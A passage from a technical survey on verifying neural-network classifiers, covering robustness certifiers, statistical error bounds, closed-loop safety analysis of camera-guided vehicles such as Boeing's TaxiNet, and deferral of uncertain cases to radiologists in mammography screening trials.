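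The certifier first computes a number *L*<sub>i,j</sub> for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the lead of class *j* over class *i* can change as the input moves. It does this once per network. It then approves an output whose top class is *j* if, for every other class *i*,

$$z_j - z_i > \varepsilon\, L_{i,j},$$

where the *z* are the raw outputs. With two classes, this is a confidence threshold. If *L* is 13 and ε is 0.3, the lead must exceed 3.9, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98. One calculation of *L* therefore proves the 2024 property for every input at that threshold.

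The certifier computes *L* by multiplying upper limits on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLUs never increase a difference, so these limits depend only on the weights. An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues estimated the stretch by repeatedly applying a layer's weights to a trial vector. That method approaches the true value from below, so it may stop too low. Tobler and colleagues use a method that approaches it from above, and they calculate with exact fractions.

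They also found three flaws in the code of the earlier certifier:

- It added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made its estimates far too small for layers with small weights. After rescaling two layers of an ordinary digit classifier, which left its true sensitivity essentially unchanged, the researchers got the certifier to report 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correct and robust at a distance of 1.58. They then found alterations within that distance that changed the answer for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
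- It approved any output whose raw values were all equal, at every distance, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. A confidence threshold above 0.5 would at least have deferred these inputs, because with *n* classes each would score 1/*n*.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produced an *L* of zero, and the certifier approved everything.

The proof rules out all three in the new code and requires a moderate amount of computation. On a laptop, computing *L* took 17 minutes for a digit network with eight layers of 128 ReLUs, and 19 hours for a network with 1,536 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. Checking an output then takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The new certifier approved 95.74% of the digit images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one, so the proof barely reduced precision.

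The bigger restriction is on the networks, which must consist of fully connected layers with ReLUs and no constant terms. The researchers also trained them specifically to have a small *L*. The photograph network was right only 57.7% of the time, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks trained for this kind of robustness. Tobler and colleagues also acknowledge that their specification describes a network with exact arithmetic, while the outputs they certify come from one that rounds. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but it can't detect rounding errors in the outputs it receives.

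### The chain of trust

A threshold guarantee holds for the running system only if every step from the theorem to the final comparison is correct. Machine-checked proofs cover different steps in TwoSafe, which tracks the difference between two runs of a network, and in the Dafny certifier.

| Link | TwoSafe | Dafny certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Two lemmas machine-checked, the rest proved on paper | Machine-checked, with some standard facts as axioms |
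| Verifier's code | Trusted | Machine-checked |
| Solver | Trusted (Gurobi) | None at run time, but Dafny's own prover is trusted |
| Compiler | Trusted | Trusted |
| Hardware and the network's arithmetic | Trusted | Trusted |
| Preprocessing | Outside the proof | Outside the proof |
| Comparison with the threshold | Outside the proof | Machine-checked for the lead in raw outputs |

Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that TwoSafe's starting sets contain exactly the pairs of nearby inputs, and that splitting a set never loses a pair. Mistakes are easy to make here, as their account of several failed encodings shows. They proved only on paper that the network is robust if the linear programs have no solution, and that the whole algorithm is sound. No proof connects any of these results to the Julia code.

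The code also relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver that itself works with rounded numbers. Rounding is a weakness in some tools. Szász and colleagues reran an older attack designed to cause numerical errors inside verifiers, and it produced wrong results in three of the eight, all three of which use optimisation.

Preprocessing can break a guarantee even if everything after it is correct. Suppose the software rescales each X-ray so that its brightest pixel becomes 1. If noise raises the brightest pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, a pixel at 0.40 goes into the network as 0.784 instead of 0.800. A change of 0.01 in the original image has become 0.016, so a proof that covers changes of up to 0.01 at the network's input doesn't apply. Engineers can include the rescaling in the function they verify, or calculate how much it can enlarge a change.

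Rounding can even affect the comparison with the threshold. Single precision can't store 0.98 exactly, and the nearest available number is about 0.98000002. If a program stores scores in single precision and the threshold in double precision, a score that should equal the threshold counts as above it. Single precision also rounds the score to exactly 1 once the gap between two raw outputs exceeds about 17.3, so no threshold can separate cases beyond that point. For two classes, comparing the raw gap with ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)) avoids this.

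### Machine-checked proofs of statistical bounds

Complete machine-checked proofs of the Clopper-Pearson bound or of split conformal coverage are hard to find, and may not exist yet. Several projects have checked parts of these proofs or related results.

*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for describing studies, which is the closest match for a threshold rule. Its software uses the proof assistant Lean to check claims about error rates and interval coverage for supported designs, including some with binomial data. Lean also checks the union bound and fixed-sequence testing, the two ways of choosing among thresholds in Learn then Test, but for tests in general it assumes each single test's error bound. If a study's stopping point depends on the data and the study gives no exact rule, the software reports that the justification is missing. This would apply to a hospital that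 keeps collecting scans until its threshold passes.

The machine-checked parts of conformal prediction proofs are mostly those that don't involve probability. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify what they call a deterministic core of their theory in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) has Lean proofs of several supporting lemmas, but takes the main inequality for reweighted conformal prediction from Tibshirani and colleagues.

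Learning theory has older examples. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers much richer classes. Both concern how well a rule learned from data will do on new cases, and neither covers a bound computed from a separate calibration sample.

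These gaps should not worry a hospital much, because the paper proofs of both bounds are short and statisticians have checked them many times. An undetected error in them is much less likely than a calibration sample with repeat patients or wrong labels, and a proof assistant cannot check whether a hospital's scans are independent.

### Changes that void a guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee apply to one particular version of the system. After a change, the hospital has to repeat some of the work.

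| Change | Logical guarantee | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Verify the new network | Compute a new bound from labelled cases that played no part in the retraining |
| Compression | Verify the smaller network, or limit its difference from the original | Score the calibration cases again and compute a new bound |
| New camera or detector | The proof still holds, but check that ε matches the new device's noise | Label cases from the new device and compute a new bound |
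| Higher threshold | The proof still holds, but check that inputs still reach the threshold | A bound on joint error still holds, but one on selective error needs a new test |
| Lower threshold | Prove the property again | Test the new threshold |
| New processor, library or batch size | Limit the rounding error again | Score the calibration cases again on the new set-up |

A new threshold needs no further test if it was on the list that the hospital fixed and corrected for in advance.

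Compression makes a network smaller or faster, for example by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits. Athavale and colleagues mention tools that compare the two versions directly. VeryDiff can prove that a network with some weights removed is equivalent to the original, and QEBVerif bounds the error from storing numbers with fewer digits. Suppose such a tool proves that compression never changes the gap between the network's two raw outputs by more than 0.7. Then the original network would clear, at a threshold of 0.98, every scan that the compressed one clears at 0.99. The original's bound on joint error therefore carries over without new labels, although the system may clear fewer scans.

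Reusing the old calibration scans after retraining saves on expensive labels, but it can weaken the guarantee if some of those scans went into the retraining. Yang and colleagues give the worst case for conformal prediction. With 999 calibration scans and a 1% target, using 500 of them for retraining can double the failure rate to 2%, because all ten permitted failures may then fall among the other 499 scans and the new patient. If all 999 went into the retraining, only a prediction set with both answers is sure to include the right one.

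Scans that weren't used in retraining can be reused, but each new version counts as another test. A hospital that plans 20 versions can divide its δ by 20, as it would for 20 groups, and then needs at least 597 cleared scans without an error. This works only if the results on those scans don't influence later versions. Once the developers look at which scans the network got wrong and retrain to fix them, the hospital needs a fresh sample.

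## From component errors to failures of a system that acts over time

If the X-ray classifier misreads one patient's scan, the next patient's scan is unaffected. A camera that helps to steer a vehicle works in a closed loop, because its output affects where the vehicle goes and so what the camera sees next. The vehicle also relies on the camera hundreds of times in a single journey. To calculate the chance of a crash from the error rate per image, we also need to know how errors add up over time and how the vehicle responds to them.

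### Six hundred frames

Suppose a vehicle uses 600 camera frames in one run, and each frame has a 0.1% chance of a missed state, meaning that the component's output, or its prediction set, doesn't contain the vehicle's true state. By the union bound, the chance of at least one missed state during the run is at most 600 × 0.1%, or 60%. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup>, or about 45%. To keep it below 1% per run, the error rate per frame has to be below about 1 in 60,000. Assuming independence hardly changes this figure, because the two calculations nearly agree when the sum of the per-frame probabilities is small.

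Neither 60% nor 45% is the probability of a crash. Some errors don't change what the vehicle does, and it can recover from others. But two errors in a row can be far worse than two errors a minute apart.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, for example, a camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

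In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu presents a simple model of this aircraft with three positions (left, on the line, right), three headings (left, straight, right) and three controller commands. The table gives the cases on the right-hand side, and those on the left are mirror images.

| True state | Command after a correct reading | What a wrong command does |
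|---|---|---|
| On the line, pointing straight | Go straight | A turn takes the aircraft to one side |
| Right of the line, pointing right | Turn left | Going straight or turning right is a failure |
| Right of the line, pointing straight | Turn left | Going straight changes nothing, turning right is a failure |
| On the line, pointing left | Turn right | Going straight takes it to the left side, turning left is a failure |

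Many wrong readings are harmless in this model. If the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, but the network places it on the line and pointing right, the controller still turns left.

Now suppose that 0.1% of frames lead to a wrong command. If these errors are independent, 45% of 600-frame runs contain at least one. But an aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight survives any single wrong command. It then needs three correct commands to return to that position and heading, and a second error during those three frames may cause a failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most about 600 × 0.1% × 0.3%, or 0.18% per run.

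If the errors always come in pairs, the same error rate gives 0.3 pairs per run on average. About 26% of runs then contain a pair, and practically all of those runs fail. Pairing the errors lowers the share of runs with any error from 45% to 26%, but it raises the share of runs that fail from less than 0.2% to about 26%. A shadow across the taxiway could easily affect two frames in a row.

### Replacing the camera and the network with probabilities

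In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated failure probabilities for a finer model with five positions. Nobody has a formula for how a taxiway looks to a camera in every kind of light and weather, so they replaced both the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each possible reading in each true state.

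The probabilities come from 11,108 labelled images. For example, the aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 of them, and the network read 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. The model therefore uses probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1% whenever the aircraft points straight. Combining these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM can then calculate the probability that the aircraft fails within a given number of steps. The network's size doesn't affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

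The researchers also tested a run-time guard, which works much like a confidence threshold. It checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When it finds one, the system rejects the reading and takes another picture, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. Accuracy on those was 66% for position, up from 62%, and 76% for heading, up from 70%.

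| True heading | Correct readings without the guard | Correct readings with the guard | Images that the guard accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Straight | 67.5% | 72.7% | 79% |
| Right | 51.6% | 63.2% | 81% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities as curves, which show that the aircraft was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far with the guard than without it, and that it very rarely aborted. Putting their error rates into the simpler three-position model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, if the two positions on each side of the line are treated as one. An aircraft that starts on the line fails within its first two images with a probability of 6.4% without the guard and 4.0% with it. The five-position model will give different figures, but neither version of this network is fit to steer an aircraft by itself.

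#### What the replacement assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two main assumptions. The images seen in use must come from the same fixed distribution as the test images, and the test images for each state must be independent draws. In the slides, Păsăreanu responds to the concern about unrepresentative images by calling this an average-case analysis and arguing that the system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the result necessary for safety, not sufficient.

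The Markov chain adds the stronger assumption that, given the aircraft's true state, an error on one image does not make an error on the next more likely. If whatever caused an error on the first image always caused one on the second too, the 6.4% in the rough calculation would become 39%. The table of probabilities can't show this dependence because it treats every image separately. For simplicity, the model also treats errors in position and heading as independent.

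The guard adds more assumptions of the same kind. The model uses an acceptance rate of 82.1% in every state, although the actual rate varies from 79% to 95% with the heading. It also treats repeated pictures as independent, so if the system allows three attempts, the chance that the guard rejects all three is 0.179³, or 0.6%. But if rain on the lens caused the first rejection, the next two pictures will probably fail as well, and the system will abort much more often than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the aircraft does not move between attempts.

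The probabilities are estimates. The researchers used another program to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but it could only handle runs of four steps within two hours. The intervals also don't account for errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model assigns that error zero probability, although the exact binomial upper bound on its rate is 0.14%.

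### The conformal shield

The guard accepts or rejects a single reading. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses split conformal prediction to give a set of possible states for each image, and allows only commands that are safe for every state in the set.

The method first assumes that the true state is known. For each state and command, it calculates the probability of failure over the next few steps if the safest possible commands follow. The shield allows the command in that state if this probability is at most a limit λ. In use, the system takes the prediction set for the current image and may choose any command that is allowed in every state in the set.

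Suppose the set contains "on the line, pointing straight" and "right of the line, pointing right". Turning left is the only safe command in the second state, and an aircraft in the first state can recover from a left turn, so the shield allows only that command. If the set instead contains "right of the line, pointing right" and "left of the line, pointing left", no command is safe in both states, and something outside the shield has to take over.

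#### Safe at each step, safe over a whole run

Scarbro and colleagues want to conclude that if the prediction sets have 99% coverage, each command is safe with 99% probability. They use "safe" in a weak sense, meaning that some choice of later commands would keep the risk of failure within λ if perception were perfect from the next step on.

They present this as a goal and do not prove it. The calibration images would have to come from the states that the shielded aircraft visits, but the shield doesn't exist until the calibration is finished. They suggest building a first shield, collecting new images with it in operation, recalibrating, and repeating. They leave for later work whether this process converges.

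Their theorem about whole runs applies only to an aircraft with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within *n* steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}.$$

At λ = 0.1, the strictest limit in the experiments, the bound over 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering the bound to 1% would require a λ of about 0.0003. Imperfect perception adds further risk. Even with 99.5% coverage for each image, if misses were independent, 14% of 30-step runs would contain at least one set without the true state.

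The experiments used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The researchers took 5,500 images from random places on a simulated taxiway, used 15% of them for calibration, and calculated the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck for runs of up to 30 steps. They again replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities, so the results depend on the same assumptions as the TaxiNet analysis. They compared the results with those of a shield that used only the network's single best estimate.

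The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the simpler shield. With higher coverage, the prediction sets were larger and the robot was very likely to get stuck, so it failed less often but completed fewer runs. Part of the reduction in failures came from runs ending early, because a stuck robot in this model can no longer leave the taxiway.

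### Calibrating on whole runs

Counting runs instead of frames avoids assumptions about how errors cluster. A run is bad if the component misses the true state in any of its frames. As with the hospital's cleared scans, 299 independent runs without a bad one are enough to bound the probability of a bad run at 1% with 95% confidence. Proving an error rate below 1 in 60,000 per frame at the same confidence would take about 180,000 frames without an error, almost exactly the number in 299 runs of 600 frames. Both calculations need the same amount of driving, but the per-run calculation requires only the runs to be independent, not the frames within them.

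Conformal prediction benefits even more from this change. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach of bounding the error at each time step and combining the results with a union bound. For runs of 90 steps and a total failure rate of 5%, the bound at each step may fail in only 0.056% of runs, and at least 1,799 calibration runs are needed for that bound to be finite. If each run is instead treated as one case, scored by its largest error, 19 runs are enough.

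A single bound on the largest error is often too loose to be useful, though. A camera may be accurate almost everywhere but poor on one bend, and the bound would then assume poor accuracy everywhere. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own bound:

1. For each calibration run, they record the largest error that occurs while the vehicle is in the region.
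2. They choose a bound that a new run's largest error in that region exceeds with a probability of at most α<sub>i</sub>.
3. They make the α<sub>i</sub> of all the regions add up to the total allowed for a run, such as 5%.

By the union bound, the errors then stay within their limits everywhere for the whole run with probability at least 95%. The bound adds one term for each region instead of one for each frame, so it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

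#### From error bounds to places the vehicle can reach

The next step is reachability analysis. A program starts with every state in which the vehicle might begin and calculates every state it could reach after one step, allowing for any perception error within the regional bound. It repeats this until the end of the run. If none of the resulting sets touches a wall or another hazard, every run whose perception errors stay within the bounds is safe. At least 95% of runs meet that condition, though like other conformal guarantees, this holds on average over calibration samples. The safety guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

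Geng and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems, with 4,000 runs for each. They used separate runs to choose the regions, calculate the bounds and test the results. They compared it with an earlier method that lets the bound vary with time instead of place.

| | By region | By time |
|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill: total width of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
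| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car on a bend: total area of the reachable sets | 2.46 m² | 2.47 m² |
| Closest approach to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The figures are for the version of each method with the smallest reachable sets. For the hill-climbing car, which estimated its position from images, dividing the states into seven regions made the sets 21% smaller than those of the earlier method. With only two regions, they were much larger. For the racing car, which used a laser scanner, the sets had practically equal areas, and the proven distance from the wall increased by about a centimetre.

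In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues gave blurred images to a network that had learned from sharp ones, with the same blur in the calibration and test runs. They present this as a test under distribution shift, but the shift was between training and calibration. The guarantee therefore covers a network that works badly under known conditions, and it would not cover blur that first appeared after calibration.

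The long computing times come from branching. When a reachable set overlaps two regions or could trigger two different commands, the program must follow each possibility separately. The researchers limit this by merging similar branches into one larger set. For the racing car, lowering the limit from 300 branches to 25 cut the computing time from 213 hours to 49, but it also reduced the proven distance from the wall from 21 cm to 9 cm.

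### Why a new controller needs new calibration runs

All the calibration runs in that study came from the same controller that the researchers then verified. This is essential because the network's error rate depends on where the controller takes the vehicle. Suppose a network misses the true state in 0.05% of frames near the centre line and 2% of frames near the edge. A cautious controller keeps the vehicle near the line 98% of the time, which gives an overall rate of 0.09%. A new controller cuts corners and spends 20% of its time near the edge. The overall rate rises to 0.44%, almost five times as high, although the network and camera are unchanged.

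In a closed loop, a new threshold is a new controller. The hospital's bound on joint error still holds at a higher threshold because the patients stay the same. Raising a vehicle's threshold makes it slow down or hand over more often, so it reaches different places and its camera records different scenes. Some of the frames it then accepts would never have been recorded under the old threshold. The old bound therefore doesn't carry over, even though the new rule is stricter. Adding a guard or a shield has the same effect.

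A table of error rates for each true state, like the one for TaxiNet, is less sensitive to a change of controller. If a new controller only spends more time at the edge, the error rates for the edge still apply. However, each row averages over a range of positions, so a controller that keeps the aircraft 7 metres from the line instead of 5 may get much worse images while staying within the same row. A change in speed can also alter the images through blur. The regional bounds of Geng and colleagues have a further weakness, since they limit the largest error during a visit to a region, and a controller that stays there longer makes a large error more likely.

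The safest remedy is to record new runs with the final controller, threshold and guard in place. This can be expensive if developers change the software every week.

### Deriving requirements from the system's safety

So far, each method has started with the network's errors and calculated what they do to the vehicle. It is also possible to start with the safety of the vehicle and work out which network outputs it can tolerate. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It has two steps:

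1. Prove that the controller and the vehicle are safe as long as the network's outputs satisfy some assumption *A*.
2. Show that the camera and network together satisfy *A*.

Both steps together prove that the whole system is safe. The first one involves no neural network, so ordinary verification tools can handle it.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds *A* automatically. The algorithm first checks that the system would be safe with perfect readings, since otherwise the fault lies in the controller. It then lets the network output anything and looks for every way the aircraft could fail. It works backwards from each failure to the last point where a reading could still have prevented it, and forbids the readings at that point that would not. The remaining sequences of readings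 form the weakest possible assumption. In the model, the system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption.

When the taxiing aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, the assumption allows only three of the nine readings, because only those three make the controller turn left. One of them is correct and the other two are harmless mistakes. Such an assumption is a more useful target than accuracy, and the slides suggest using rules like it to train and test the network. A developer could then ignore harmless errors and concentrate on those that can take the aircraft off the pavement.

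#### Monitoring the assumption

The second step is the difficult one, because it is infeasible to prove that a camera and a large network satisfy *A* in all weather. Instead, the system can monitor *A* during operation and enter a safe state as soon as a reading violates it.

The system can't check this assumption directly, because it depends on the aircraft's true position, which the system needs the network to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive a version that refers only to the sequence of readings. This version is at least as strict, since it must guarantee safety for every true state consistent with those readings.

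For example, suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight, and a reading makes the controller turn right. According to the model, the aircraft must now be right of the line and pointing right. If the next reading doesn't make the controller turn left, the monitor stops the aircraft. In the earlier rough calculation, this would change a 6.4% chance of failure within two images into a 6.4% chance of an emergency stop.

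The monitor needs no calibration sample, and its guarantee holds for any images and any network. But it needs a correct model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust of wind moves the aircraft in a way the model excludes, the monitor will track the wrong state. The aircraft must also be able to stop safely when the monitor intervenes. Because the monitor may stop the aircraft often, Pasareanu's slides also describe calculating how often it would do so with a more accurate network and a less accurate one.

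### Perception contracts

A perception contract combines the two steps in a form that suits continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from a set *R* of safe states in which the vehicle would remain forever with perfect perception. The contract then lists, for each state in *R*, the outputs that the network may give. It must satisfy two conditions:

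- **Correctness:** whatever permitted output the controller receives, the vehicle's next state is still in *R*.
- **Conformance:** the real network gives only permitted outputs, in all the lighting and weather that the contract covers.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the vehicle starts in *R*, it is still in *R* after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. Risk therefore doesn't accumulate over time, whereas it would if each frame added its own small chance of failure. Engineers can prove correctness from the model of the vehicle and its controller, but in practice they can only test conformance, because it is a claim about real images.

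A statistical bound is best applied to contract violations over whole runs. If engineers record whole runs and count a run as bad when any output breaks the contract, a 1% bound on bad runs is also a 1% bound on unsafe runs. Harmless errors don't count against the system, because the contract permits them. However, the runs must come from the final controller.

#### Correcting the output during operation

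The contract gives the permitted outputs for a known state. In operation, the system has only the output and must infer the state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract by finding, for each output, all the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the car ahead might be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres away, the controller assumes it is 12 metres away.

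The safety proof requires that any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is safe at 12 metres is also safe at 20, but much less reasonable for position within a lane. Miao and colleagues give distance from the lane's centre as an example of a danger measure, but this ignores which side the car is on. If the car might be 80 cm to the left or 70 cm to the right, the left position counts as more dangerous, and steering right to correct it could push the car out of its lane if it is actually on the right. The conformal shield would look for a command that is safe in both positions and report that it was stuck if none existed.

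In the experiment, a simulated car followed another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios (73%) safe and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8%.

Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to violations of conformance, meaning that the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set of possible states. They had trained another network on about 5,000 examples to estimate this set, and on new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a 600-frame run would include about 53 misses, so the proof would apply to hardly any complete run. The correction still prevented most of the failures, presumably because many of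 the misses were harmless.

The results also differ greatly between controllers.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The perception networks, the correction, the tracks and the weather were the same for all three controllers. A safety figure measured with the third controller would have been badly wrong for a car that used the first.

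## What happens to the cases that are deferred

Deferring a case is only safe if the fallback handles it well. For a rule with acceptance rate *a*,

$$\text{system error} = a \times \text{selective error} + (1-a) \times \text{fallback's error on deferred cases}.$$

The bounds on selective error cover only the cases the classifier does not defer. Suppose the hospital's radiologists err on 2% of scans when they read all of them, counting both missed abnormalities and false alarms. The classifier defers 30% of the scans, and the radiologists err on 6% of these because they find the same scans hard as the classifier does. The classifier errs on 0.5% of the scans it clears, which is within its 1% target.

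| Scans per 10,000 | Errors if radiologists read everything | Errors if the classifier clears 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 that the classifier is confident about | 20 (0.29%) | 35 (0.5%) |
| 3,000 that it defers | 180 (6%) | 180 (6%) |
| All 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 215 (2.15%) |

The system meets its target but makes more errors than the radiologists would alone, because they err on only 0.29% of the easy scans. Even a perfect classifier would only reduce the system error to 1.8%. The hospital might accept 15 more errors in exchange for 7,000 fewer readings, but the selective error alone doesn't show that trade-off.

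### When deferral reduces errors

If radiologists read the deferred scans as well as before, the system has a lower error rate than radiologists alone exactly when the classifier makes fewer errors than they would on the scans it clears. This depends on how much the scans that are hard for the classifier overlap with those that are hard for radiologists. If the radiologists' errors were unrelated to the classifier's score, they would err on 2% of the deferred scans too, and the system error would be 0.35% + 0.6%, or 0.95%, less than half the radiologists' own error rate. The classifier's selective error and the radiologists' overall error are the same in both versions of the example, so we can't tell from these two figures whether deferral will help.

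The classifier and the radiologists can share a blind spot. If both tend to miss small tumours behind the heart, deferring a scan that shows one doesn't help the patient. The hospital may not notice the problem, because the radiologists who label the calibration scans will miss the same tumours.

The radiologists' performance may also change once they receive only the deferred scans. Suppose a better classifier errs on 0.1% of cleared scans. It makes 7 errors where the radiologists made 20, or 13 fewer per 10,000 patients. If the radiologists' error rate on the deferred scans rises from 6% to 6.43%, they make 13 more errors, which cancels the improvement.

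### Bounding the fallback's errors

The hospital can bound the system error without any data on deferred scans if it assumes that radiologists read them as well as before. Their errors on deferred scans are then among the errors they used to make when they read every scan, so the second term is at most 2%, and the system error is at most 2% plus the joint error of 0.35%. The joint error thus limits how much worse the new system can be than the old one, even though it was too lenient as a target for the cleared scans.

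To drop that assumption, the hospital has to measure the radiologists' errors while the system is in use. Suppose it finds 60 errors in 1,000 random deferred scans and 5 in 1,000 random cleared scans. With δ = 0.025 for each, the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds on the error rates are 7.7% and 1.2%. At 70% acceptance, the system error is at most 3.1% with 95% confidence. If the hospital only wants the total error rate, it can sample 2,000 patients at random, whether or not their scans were deferred. If it finds 43 errors, a single upper bound on the total is 2.8%.

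The true answers must come from a source other than the radiologist whose reading is being checked, such as a panel, a CT scan or later follow-up. The sample should also cover many radiologists and shifts, since errors made by one tired person on one night are not independent. A new threshold requires a new sample because it changes which scans the radiologists receive.

### Three mammography studies

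The first evidence on deferral in medicine came from replaying old cases. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports on one such study of breast screening, in which software handled the mammograms it was confident about and left the rest to radiologists. The combination found 89.8% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.4% of normal examinations. The average radiologist achieved 87.2% and 93.4%, and the software alone 84.6% and 91.3%, so adding the software improved the results even though it was less accurate than the average radiologist. CoDoC, a 2023 Google system that learned when to rely on an AI and when to defer to a clinician, was also tested on past cases. These studies use decisions that radiologists made before the software existed, so they can't show whether radiologists behave differently when working with it.

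PRAIM, the largest study of the same approach in routine use, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest untagged. Two radiologists still read every examination. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests.

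Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15% lower. This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as well as they did in the study. But those examinations contained about 14 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall, so the radiologists would have been reading a very different mix of cases.

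The radiologists in PRAIM changed their behaviour in a way the researchers had not planned for. They could choose whether to use the new software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in the list beforehand. Some read the tagged examinations with the new software and then went back to their old viewer for the others, so the software often gave no help on the cases it deferred. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their statistical analysis to correct for the resulting bias.

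Radiologists may also have trusted the tag too much. In the group that used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the group without it, where they couldn't see the tag while reading, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. This is weak evidence, because the counts are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

In the second study, GEMINI, software sent cases back to people who had already passed them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran software alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in Scotland. In 1,345 cases the software suggested a recall and the radiologists had not. Senior readers reviewed these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of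 the 11 women had already been through an extra review before the software flagged them. Combining people and software helps when they miss different cases, as they clearly did here.

GEMINI also simulated using the software in place of the second reader when neither it nor the first reader flagged a case for recall. Combined with the extra review, this would have cut the number of readings by up to 31%. As de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation assumes that a change in workload doesn't affect how well people read. They also don't yet know how many cancers went undetected, because finding out requires three years of follow-up.

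The Swedish MASAI trial is the best test of that assumption, because it changed radiologists' actual workload and assigned women at random. The software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on its estimate of the risk. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives interim results for 80,033 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. They recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% in the control group. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the full trial of 105,934 women found no increase in cancers missed between screening rounds.

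This is encouraging, but a person still read every mammogram, so MASAI doesn't show what happens when software clears cases alone. The trial's lead researcher also said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team was still studying how well radiologists read low-risk and high-risk examinations separately.

The results depend a good deal on how people work with the software. Across more than a million examinations, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that triage of this general kind reduced recalls by 11% on average. When software instead acted as an independent reader, changes in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that whether recalls rise or fall seems to depend on the triage threshold and on how the clinic resolves disagreements, rather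 than on the algorithm.

### Workload, vigilance and knowing that the machine was unsure

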